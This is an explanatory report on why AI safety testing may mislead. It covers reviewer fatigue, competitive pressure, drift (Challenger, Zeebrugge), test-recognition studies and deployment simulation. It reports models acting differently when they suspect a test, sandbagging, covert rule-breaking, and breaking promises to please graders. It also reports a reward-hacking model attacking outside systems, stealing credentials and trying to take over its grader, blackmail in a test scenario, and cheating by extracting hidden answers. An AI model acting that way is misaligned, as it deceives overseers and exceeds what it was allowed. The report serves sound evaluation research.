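Many developers require a person to approve an agent's riskier commands, or to review its code before it enters a shared system. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 99.9% of the time and may go months without learning of a mistake. Reading carefully takes effort every day and almost never changes the decision.

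Requests become harder to review carefully as their number grows. A reviewer with six hours a day can spend six minutes on each of 60 requests, but only one minute on each of 360. Faster releases add to the number of requests if each new model can do more and staff give it more work. Reviewers may also trust a new model because they trusted the old one.

It can be sensible to check less when requests really are harmless, but a short record without accidents does little to show whether the agent is safe or just hasn't received a dangerous request yet. Barrett and colleagues describe regulators making the same mistake when they relax rules after a period without accidents that may just have been luck. A developer can test whether its reviewers are still paying attention by planting dangerous requests among the real ones, but somebody has to keep writing new ones as the agents and their tasks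 change.

### The cost of delay

Suppose four more weeks of testing have a 1% chance of catching a fault that would otherwise do $20 billion of damage. The expected benefit is $200 million. If the developer would have to pay for only a quarter of the damage, its own expected benefit is $50 million. Without strong competitors, a delay might cost it $10 million a week, or $40 million in total, so the extra testing would be worthwhile. If customers can switch to a rival, the delay might cost $20 million a week, or $80 million in total. The developer then does better by releasing the model without the extra testing, even though the expected damage to everyone is much larger than the cost of waiting.

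In the 2026 policy, Anthropic gave a different reason for no longer committing to safeguards regardless of what competitors do. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. This could be true of any single company's pause, but if every leading developer accepts the argument, none will pause, even when all of them would have preferred to stop together. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

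The policy includes a check on this reasoning. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, if a decision to go ahead depends partly on how much Anthropic adds to existing risk, the board of directors and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report. This gives them a chance to object, but it does not reduce the disadvantages of delay.

Competition also affects outside evaluators, because developers give them access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with companies, and that short testing windows and limited access seem to result. After release, customers who depend on a model make it harder to withdraw. Barrett and colleagues point out that people may be unwilling to take a system offline even when they recognise that they should, because too much relies on it.

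### Normalisation of deviance and drift

Sociologists and engineers studied how safety erodes in this way long before it became a concern in AI. The best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes how engineers and managers repeatedly examined the damage and judged the shuttle safe to fly, and how each judgement became part of the basis for the next. She calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which a departure from expected performance gradually becomes normal to the people who work with it.

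Most of these people were following the rules. The evidence looked less clear before the accident than after it. A flight with damage might be followed by one with less or none, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Damage outside the expected range seemed unlikely to recur, while frequent damage came to look like a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers advised against flying below 53°F before the last launch, which took place at 36°F, but didn't have enough data to persuade the managers.

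Before Challenger, the shuttle had completed 24 launches without a disaster. That record was compatible with a failure rate of up to 12% per flight by the calculation behind the rule of three, even if all the flights had been alike. But Vaughan notes that the safe returns strengthened the belief that the damage was no threat. NASA had also cut its safety staff while increasing the number of flights, which left it less able to question that belief. In 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry after insulating foam hit its wing, a kind of damage that NASA had also come to accept.

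Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) offers a more general theory of this erosion. He pictures an organisation's possible ways of working as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation fails financially; beyond the second, its staff have more work than they can manage; and beyond the third, its work is no longer safe. Managers push for efficiency, which moves the work away from financial failure, and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the safety boundary. If the work crosses that boundary and the organisation cannot bring it back, an accident may follow.

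Backup safeguards can hide this movement. Rasmussen observes that when a system has several layers of protection, a breach of one has no immediate, visible effect. In the earlier example, three independent safeguards each miss 1 dangerous case in 100. Losing one lets through a hundred times as many dangerous cases, but the company may see no accidents before or after the change. The people responsible for the other two safeguards may also be relaxing them because they believe the third still works.

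Rasmussen found this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. Separate groups, each trying to keep costs down, had made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, docking and schedules, and none could easily see the combined effect. He doubted that wider safety margins would solve the problem, because people tend to adapt and use them up. He recommended showing staff where the boundary is and letting them practise working near it.

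Evidence for these theories comes largely from accident investigations, so it is hard to say how often organisations drift without having an accident, or notice the drift and correct it. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a computer simulation, so the forces Rasmussen described are enough to produce it in a model. The simulation does not show how strong those forces are at any particular company, including an AI developer.

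### Three safety analyses of internal coding agents

Carlucci and colleagues looked for ways similar problems could arise at an AI company. They applied three methods from safety engineering to an agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They reconstructed a generic company from developers' publications, laws and research, and assumed it already had extensive logging, automated monitoring, human code review and restrictions on what the agent could access.

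Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks whether a planned system of control fully specifies who can take each action, what information they receive, and how their work fits with everyone else's. Carlucci and colleagues found that developers' published documents describe access controls and monitoring in some detail but are much vaguer about who is in charge. The documents name nobody as responsible for four tasks, including reporting incidents and using the authority to pause or restrict a model. One named officer can expand a model's deployment before an audit is complete, but the documents name no counterpart with the authority to reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues note that companies may have assigned these roles without saying so publicly.

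System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding how an action meant to keep a system safe could itself be unsafe, for example because someone takes it too late. In one scenario, the safety team orders an agent to shut down after it has already produced harmful output. The alert may have spent too long in a queue, or the team may have recognised the problem at once but had to wait for approval. The agent's shutdown mechanism works in both cases, so testing it alone would not reveal the delay.

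The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for trouble that arises from ordinary variation in people's work, even when every safeguard operates as designed. It produced four patterns:

- Controls drift together. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the amount of code grows.
- A new model replaces the old one overnight, but the monitoring is still calibrated to the old one.
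- Code written by the agent fills the company's codebase, including the tests and examples against which people judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and end up confirming the explanation when they should be judging the code independently.

Removing a monitoring rule that has caught nothing can be a reasonable decision and still reduce safety. If a rule is meant to catch something that happens once in 10,000 sessions, there is about a 90% chance that it will have nothing to catch in the first 1,000. An engineer who deletes it because it has produced only false alarms may be removing a safeguard that works as intended.

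Faster releases affect the second pattern most directly. Suppose it takes three weeks to recalibrate the monitoring for a new model. The monitoring is then out of date 12% of the time if a release comes every 26 weeks, and 43% of the time if one comes every seven weeks.

Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data from a real laboratory and have not confirmed that any of these patterns occur in practice. They used language models to suggest some candidate hazards and then reviewed the suggestions. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades monitoring. The analyses are most useful for identifying what a company should measure. A developer could track the time between an alert and a response, the number and age of exceptions to its rules, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. If these figures stay stable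 as releases speed up, that would be evidence against the drift that FRAM describes.

### The case for frequent small releases

When a developer releases less often, its model still changes as much over a year, but more of the changes reach users at once. If the developer instead releases each improvement when it is ready, evaluators can concentrate on what is new, and the shortage in the first example may disappear. If a small update needs only a quarter of a full assessment, or 225 person-days, evaluators have more than three times that in a seven-week interval.

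Small updates also make faults easier to trace. If one of 32 changes in a big release causes a problem, engineers who can rule out half of the remaining changes in each round of testing need five rounds to find it, whereas with only one change they know immediately where to look. Customers may also find it easier to return to the previous version, since they will have had less time to build their work around the new one.

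Early use can reveal problems that evaluators might never think to test for. In an example from OpenAI's monitoring of its internal work, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, and the agent disabled security notifications because it took the instruction to cover them. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic defended an iterative approach on similar grounds. It said that nobody could anticipate which safeguards would be right for much more advanced models, so it would keep measuring and adjusting. On this view, a developer who delays release to test longer may spend that time looking for the wrong problems.

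A simple calculation shows when this works. Let *r* be the chance that a task goes wrong, *v* the number of tasks a day, *T* the number of days it takes to fix a fault after noticing it, and *d* the chance that somebody notices any given failure. The expected number of failures before the fix is about

1/*d* + *r* × *v* × *T*

The first term is the number of failures up to and including the first one that somebody notices, and the second is the number during the repair. Suppose one task in 10,000 goes wrong, users notice half of the failures, and a fix takes two days. With a million tasks a day, the developer can expect about 202 failures. If it first releases the update for only 1% of those tasks, it can expect about four. When the failures are small errors that users can correct, this limited release does little harm and can reveal a fault that thousands of laboratory tests might have missed.

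The case depends on people being able to see the harm. If somebody notices only one failure in 1,000, the first term alone is 1,000 failures. At 1% of normal use, with about one failure a day, reaching that number would take almost three years. In that time, a developer on a seven-week schedule would release about 20 more updates, each of which could build on the undetected fault.

People also have to respond correctly to what they see. NASA could inspect the damage after each shuttle flight, make repairs and fly again, much as the iterative approach recommends. The repairs seemed to work, so NASA gradually came to accept the damage. Frequent feedback didn't prevent the disaster, because people took the earlier damage as evidence that the shuttle could tolerate it.

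Small updates to an AI model can also have wide effects. When researchers made models sound warmer, for example, the models also became more error-prone. Testing only for warmth would have missed this, and an assessment that covers every possible side effect may take almost as much work as a full one. The reduction from 900 person-days to 225 is therefore plausible for an isolated change to a monitoring rule, but much less certain when a developer retrains the model.

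The argument fails most clearly when the first failure is catastrophic or irreversible. A developer can correct a model that gives bad travel advice, but it cannot recall a pathogen that a model helped someone make, or retrieve a copy of a model that has escaped to computers outside the developer's control. OpenAI accepts that some failures are too rare to appear in ordinary use or too serious to risk there, and uses automated auditors to search for them in controlled environments. For such hazards, the developer has to test the model before giving it the access it would need to cause harm, which may mean before internal use as well as public release.

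## Controlled experiments on how test conditions change behaviour

A developer who tests a model before giving it dangerous access assumes that it will behave roughly the same way outside the test. To check that assumption, researchers need to know whether the model recognises the test, whether it says so and whether it changes its behaviour as a result. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses that these are different. A model can recognise a test and behave as usual, or change its behaviour without mentioning that it recognised the test.

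### Telling a test from real use

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early measurement, made by Needham and colleagues in 2025, of how well models recognise tests. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, half from tests and half from real use, with equal numbers of chats and agent tasks in each half. Nine models then judged whether each transcript came from a test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks, where human reviewers scored 0.996. On chats, which were harder to classify, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77 and the humans scored 0.81.

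Testers could remove some of the cues, such as odd formatting and synthetic web pages. Others are harder to remove. Gemini 2.5 Pro could name the specific benchmark behind some transcripts, and adding realistic detail does not disguise a test if the model already recognises its questions.

The experiment measured how well models can recognise tests when asked. A model that classifies transcripts correctly may never consider whether it is being tested while it is fixing a customer's code, and The Decoder reports that the question itself sometimes made models suspect a test. The models also labelled too many transcripts as tests, which affects how misleading a test can be. Suppose a model classifies 90% of real tests and 30% of live tasks as tests, and misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it classifies as real and in none of the others. Its failure rate is 0.1% in testing and 0.7% in live use. The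 test understates the danger by a factor of seven, which is serious, but the gap would be much larger if the model could tell the two apart perfectly, because it would then never misbehave in testing.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) repeats the measurement on a larger scale, with eight experiments on 37 open models from seven families. It reports that detection varies with a model's family, size and type of training. It also examines whether models detect tests or only react to the format tests usually come in. It concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

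*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises another 2026 benchmark, which separates how recognisable a task is from how inclined a model is to act once it recognises the task. The benchmark let researchers switch individual cues on and off in matched pairs of safety and capability tasks. Models were more sensitive to the safety tests, which is the worse result for developers because they rely on those tests to find out what a model tends to do.

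### Awareness that models do not write down

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Evaluators often search this text for remarks such as "this looks like a test". Counting these remarks is easy, but it gives only a lower limit on how often a model detects that it is being tested.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of models that appeared to consider a grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, without writing about it. Using a monitor that reads a model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Højmark and colleagues also examined two unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3,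 which reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. At least 7% of transcripts therefore contained such an action without any stated reasoning behind it.

Training can widen the gap between how often models recognise tests and how often they say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored higher on safety benchmarks without mentioning a test. A developer who relied on counting such mentions would have mistaken the higher scores for a real improvement in safety.

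OpenAI uses a wider term, metagaming, for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. Researchers can identify metagaming without deciding whether a model believes it is in training, in an evaluation or in live use. This helps because models sometimes use these terms interchangeably or switch between them. A model can reason about its graders and then ignore them, so metagaming is not misconduct in itself.

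Which transcripts count is also a matter of judgement. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical post on the forum LessWrong, re-examines OpenAI's published examples. In one, the model was answering a question from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about their own circumstances. Such a question would be hard to answer well without thinking about training and testing, so the example is weak evidence of what the model does during ordinary work.

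### From recognition to behaviour

According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour is mixed. Some of it is correlational. For example, Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that models that mention a test also tend to behave more safely. But an absurdly dangerous request might prompt a model both to refuse and to remark that somebody must be testing it, in which case the remark would not have caused the refusal.

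Researchers can test whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour by intervening on that awareness. Aranguri and Bloom found that awareness itself raised the refusal rate of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, on a set of requests related to national security and public safety. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* cites earlier experiments in which altering the internal activity that represents awareness of a test changed models' compliance with harmful requests. So awareness can affect behaviour, at least in some models and on some tests.

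The effect of evaluation awareness depends on the kind of test the model's reasoning describes. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that a model is more likely to comply when its reasoning treats a request as a test of capability. If half of a model's remarks about being tested concern safety and half concern capability, they could have opposite effects on its refusal rate and leave the average unchanged. The paper recommends reporting each kind of awareness separately, and suggests that suppressing all awareness at once is probably not a useful goal.

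Changing only the model's suspicion is also difficult. After Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional user, Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations, built its own version of the scenario. Opus 4 identified the first draft as a test. The researchers changed the names, added unrelated emails and made the incriminating ones subtler, until the model's reasoning no longer mentioned a test. They also wrote three versions of an instruction to consider long-term consequences. With the most forceful version, Opus 4 confronted the user in all five runs and blackmailed him in one. With the mildest, it confronted him once and never blackmailed him.

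Wording alone could therefore change the result a great deal in a scenario that the model had apparently stopped recognising as a test. But the sample was tiny, and no blackmail in five runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 45%. The extra emails that hid the test also changed the situation, so comparing the first draft with the last could not isolate the effect of awareness.

### Training against covert actions

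Apollo Research and OpenAI met the same difficulty in September 2025, in an experiment meant to make models safer. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained o3 to reason about written rules against deception before acting. Its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks.

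The trained model also reasoned more often about being in an evaluation. Covert actions may therefore have fallen because the training made the model more honest, or because it made the model better at spotting tests of honesty. To separate these explanations, the researchers compared the model's behaviour with and without such reasoning. Reasoning about an evaluation reduced covert actions, so awareness of being tested explains at least part of the low rate.

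Test awareness would have to be nearly complete to explain the whole fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. Suppose the training had no effect on the model's honesty, so that it still acted covertly in 13% of the tests it failed to recognise and in none of the others. It would then have to recognise about 97% of the tests to reach 0.4%. Counting the model's remarks about being tested can't rule this out, because models often notice without saying so. The result is good evidence that the training changed behaviour in tests, but weaker evidence about how much it would change behaviour in live use.

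Højmark and colleagues also warn that the training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model had been more aware of its graders during training. Such a model may be learning which answers its graders want in particular settings, and it would have no reason to apply the lesson elsewhere.

### Opposite beliefs about a grader

One model can be honest in a test because its developer wants honesty, and another can be equally honest because it expects the grader to reward it. Their behaviour looks the same as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI created cases where what the developer wanted conflicted with what the grader rewarded.

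They did not simply describe the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a model may disbelieve such a description or take it for a trap. When they set a grader's stated wishes against a user's, GPT-5.5 concluded that this was a test and sided with the user. Their main method was to change the model's beliefs through training:

1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on invented memos, articles and papers about a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences.
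3. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed an AI system acting on it, so that the copies could not just imitate an example. In the main task, a model must promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain editing tool, and then cannot finish its coding assignment without that tool. Højmark and colleagues tried this on an early and a late version of o3 from a training run aimed at capability, with no safety training. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which each copy broke its promise.

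| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed about the grader. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could escape bad consequences by falsifying a report to regulators.

The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. This direction is more troubling for evaluators, because a model may be honest only during a test that obviously grades honesty. The early version broke its promise less often under both beliefs than it had before reading the documents, probably because documents about honesty bring the subject to mind.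 The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They tested four successive versions of o3 on conflicts between the style the grader preferred and the style preferred by users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was between two of the other parties. If the later versions had merely absorbed the documents better, their choices should have changed by a similar amount in those conflicts too. The shift towards the grader was uneven, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

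They also checked the method by training one model to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but it failed for the user-pleasing model on three of four sets of tasks, where the grader still had slightly more influence. In another check, they used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For one based on Kimi K2.5, which had a weaker tendency to cheat, it rose from 2 to 15.

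These results come from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and none of the o3 versions tested was the one OpenAI released. The extra training produces a new model, which could differ from the original in more than its beliefs. The method also took a lot of adjustment before it worked, so if it showed no effect in another model, researchers would not know whether that model ignored its grader or the documents had not changed its beliefs.

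The experiment varies what a model believes a grader wants, but not whether it believes a grader exists. Real use has no grader in the ordinary sense, though a model might treat a monitor or a satisfied customer as one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, gives an example in which a late version of o3 was asked for a random odd number and answered 4. Next to the request was a stray block of data with a reference to a grader that rewarded even numbers. Customers' files also contain plenty of stray text, and it is unclear how often a model would take it as evidence of a grader.

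### A model trained on tasks it could cheat

Reinforcement learning sometimes rewards a model for cheating, which is called reward hacking. This can happen when a coding task accepts any program that passes the tests and the model can edit the tests. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew were open to cheating. They regard the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, as a plausible stand-in for what ordinary training might produce if a developer made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

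They then put Hacker-Opus through simulated cybersecurity tests based on real incidents. In one, they told the model it had access to the real internet and that nothing outside the test was a permitted target. It attacked outside systems anyway, after describing them as real. In another, it stole credentials for the computer cluster it was working on, used the AI platform Hugging Face to try to fetch the answers, and tried to take over the grader. A third simulation included notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face but decided against it for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus saw the notes and then attacked Hugging Face to get the answers. The model from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

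Hacker-Opus would give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader, but it appeared aligned in evaluations with no clear grader or no high-scoring way to misbehave. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current task. They also found it very hard to detect any problem with the model using normal alignment tests.

Hacker-Opus behaved worse when it could see a grader. This reverses the usual worry about evaluation awareness, which is that a model will behave well because it suspects a test, and so look safer in testing than in live use. A test with a visible score might make Hacker-Opus look more dangerous than it would be in an ordinary conversation, while an alignment test without a score would make it look safer than it would be in any live task that resembled a graded one. Such tasks may be common. For example,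 a customer who asks an agent to make a failing test suite pass has given it something very like a grader, though the simulations do not establish whether the model would treat it as one.

Qi and colleagues chose environments that invite cheating, so the experiment shows what reward hacking can cause, but not what a released model contains. They tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for the real incidents. After security incidents involving its own models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can solve only by breaking the rules.

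### Single prompts and developing conversations

Test conditions can also mislead when the model doesn't know it is being tested. Many safety tests send a model one request and record whether it refuses. According to Business Standard, Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that such tests, and refusal rates in general, may not show how models behave in real situations. In one of the paper's examples, a user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, but the conversation gradually reveals a plan for a romance scam.

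Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says, so that conversations develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. Evaluators should also count unnecessary refusals, because a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that rewards refusal but would not help somebody in distress.

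A stricter rule for failure will produce more failures even if the conversation has no effect on the model. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of responding inappropriately to any message. It would fail 2% of single-prompt tests, but 33% of 20-message conversations if one inappropriate response counts as failure. To show that the earlier conversation matters, testers would also have to give the model the final request on its own and compare the two failure rates. The paper itself recommends that developers distinguish tests that observe behaviour from tests that establish its cause.

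Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their predictions of OpenAI's live traffic. Most people who use ChatGPT are not steering it towards a scam, so longer simulations may add little to an estimate of average behaviour but still be necessary for finding out what someone can achieve by patiently manipulating the model.

The results of simulated conversations also depend on the judge, which is often another model. Anthropic warns that an automated judge may pass a response because it contains a safety warning, even if harmful information follows. Judges may also rate answers higher if they are longer or come from a model made by the same company as the judge.

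### What Anthropic concedes about its own evaluations

Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that evaluation awareness weakens its evidence. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company's models recognised evaluations and changed their behaviour in some scenarios. Anthropic also considers it possible that the models do this more consistently, and understand the monitoring around them better, than its researchers believe.

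Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A model might do this because a person told it to, or because a low score would improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Either kind of sandbagging would undermine the argument that a model is safe because it cannot do harm.

Anthropic has tried to make its tests more realistic by building scenarios from real internal transcripts and connecting them to realistic infrastructure. It does not expect this to be enough, because its measures of test awareness are also imperfect. If a model stops mentioning tests after such a change, it may have stopped noticing them or only stopped saying so. Anthropic therefore intends to keep other sources of evidence that do not rely on realistic tests, such as monitoring models after deployment.

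Anthropic has also reported some reassuring evidence from an attempt to train models to reason about malicious tasks without detection. Monitoring both the reasoning and the outputs prevented this. The result only covers what the models of the time could hide, so the experiment needs repeating as models improve.

### A result that depends on how cheating counts

A model sometimes changes what a test measures by cheating on it. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one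 task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

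The same set of runs can produce different time horizons depending on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that each take a person a day. It solves 30 as intended, cheats on 30 and fails 40. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the testers leave those attempts out and 60% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so it is longer than a day only if cheating counts as success.

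None of the three rules for counting cheating attempts is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for exploiting a flaw in the test that a real job might not have. Excluding cheating attempts removed all the data from several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three resulting estimates a robust measurement.

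METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. The conclusion therefore did not rest on the test that had gone wrong. A table that listed only "11.3 hours" would omit both the problem with the test and the other evidence METR used.

METR took some reassurance from the cheating because the model misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught related incidents. This suggested that the company would also notice more serious misconduct. METR would be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in recorded misconduct could mean that the model had improved or that it was hiding more, and METR believes that outsiders cannot tell which from a traditional pre-release evaluation. OpenAI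 had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR changed no conclusions as a result, but it advises the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Predicting one simulation from others

Despite these problems, tests still provide some information about how models behave. Huang and colleagues used short tests to score models on 13 aspects of behaviour, including power-seeking, cyber capability and deception. The models' combined scores had a correlation of 0.84 with their failure rates in longer simulations, so their behaviour must be at least partly consistent from one artificial setting to another.

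The correlation is imprecise. With only 13 models, a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.95, and the models are not fully independent because five belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. The score was better at ranking models than at predicting which scenario would cause trouble. Within each of the four types of scenario, the correlation was between 0.51 and 0.64.

Capability does not explain the ranking. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed less often. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each model evaded monitoring. They also used the scores to choose what to correct through further training and monitoring, which lowered the measured risk. That reduction is better evidence that the scores capture something real about the models than a correlation would be.

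The failure rates partly reflect how the models responded to the specific scenarios. In one case, the agent kept a hidden copy of attack code after its instructions told it to. That is dangerous, but it shows obedience to a harmful instruction at least as much as any motive of the model's own, and few customers would write such an instruction. Only cases that the automated monitor, GPT-4.1, missed counted as failures, so a better monitor would have lowered the failure rates without any change in the models.

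The correlation also cannot show whether the models behave differently outside simulations. Suppose ten models misbehave in 1% to 10% of short tests, and each misbehaves exactly twice as often in long ones. The correlation between the two rates is 1. It would still be 1 if all ten models were harmless in live use, or if the model with the best scores were the most dangerous because it was the best at recognising tests. A tendency to behave well when observed would lower a model's failure rate in both short and long tests, which would help produce the correlation.

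The battery is still useful for choosing which models and scenarios to examine more closely, though a battery that couldn't even predict other simulations would be hard to trust. It could support a claim about live use if the longer simulations resembled live work closely enough, but researchers would need separate evidence that they do. The most direct evidence would come from using tests to predict a model's behaviour and then checking the prediction against what the same model does for real users, as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT traffic.

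## Comparisons of the same models in tests and in live use

OpenAI uses deployment simulation to predict how often an unreleased model will misbehave in real use. The model continues real conversations that people had with an earlier model. After the release, researchers count how often the model misbehaves with real users and compare that rate with the rate in the simulation. A second OpenAI study compared how coding agents behaved in an ordinary safety test and in similar situations in live work. Both studies measure the evaluation gap directly, and together they found that tests can overestimate or underestimate misbehavior in real use.

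### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. They pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. They add any new kinds to their list, fix the instructions that an automated grader will use to recognise each kind, and record how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
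5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

Suppose someone asked the old model three questions about a tax form. The new model reads all three questions and the old model's first two answers, and writes its own answer to the third. If it makes up a tax rule, the graders count a fabricated fact. If they find 30 fabricated facts in 100,000 replies, the forecast for live use is the same rate.

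This method doesn't require anyone to think up a test about tax forms, and it uses the same mix of easy and difficult requests that users really send. The last step is also unusual, because a score of 95% on deliberately difficult prompts doesn't estimate how often anything will happen in live use, so a later count can't show that the score was wrong.

### Forecasts for four releases

Williams and colleagues tried the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate speech or encouraging a user's emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing the output of a tool.

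Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts could not have been influenced by the live results, because the researchers registered them before looking. They registered a first set on 6 March, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, too late to inform the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. For the earlier models, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

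The researchers compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a standard test set that OpenAI uses in its system cards. The set consists of real prompts that have led earlier models to misbehave, and it covers nine of the 20 behaviours. In 13 cases, the rate of one of these nine behaviours in live use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

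Three of those 13 cases concerned extremist content. None of the four models had failed in this way on the standard set, so its results could not predict a rise or a fall. In the other ten cases, the simulation had a much smaller advantage, as it was right nine times and the standard set seven. When rates changed by less than 1.5-fold, the simulation got the direction right in 8 of 14 cases and the standard set in 9. Small changes matter less, but a developer does not know before release which changes will be small.

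Predicting the rate is harder than predicting the direction. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 30 times in 100,000 messages would be 20 or 45. The largest errors were about ten times bigger. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were too low for 12 of the 20 behaviours, too high for seven, and correct to one decimal place for one.

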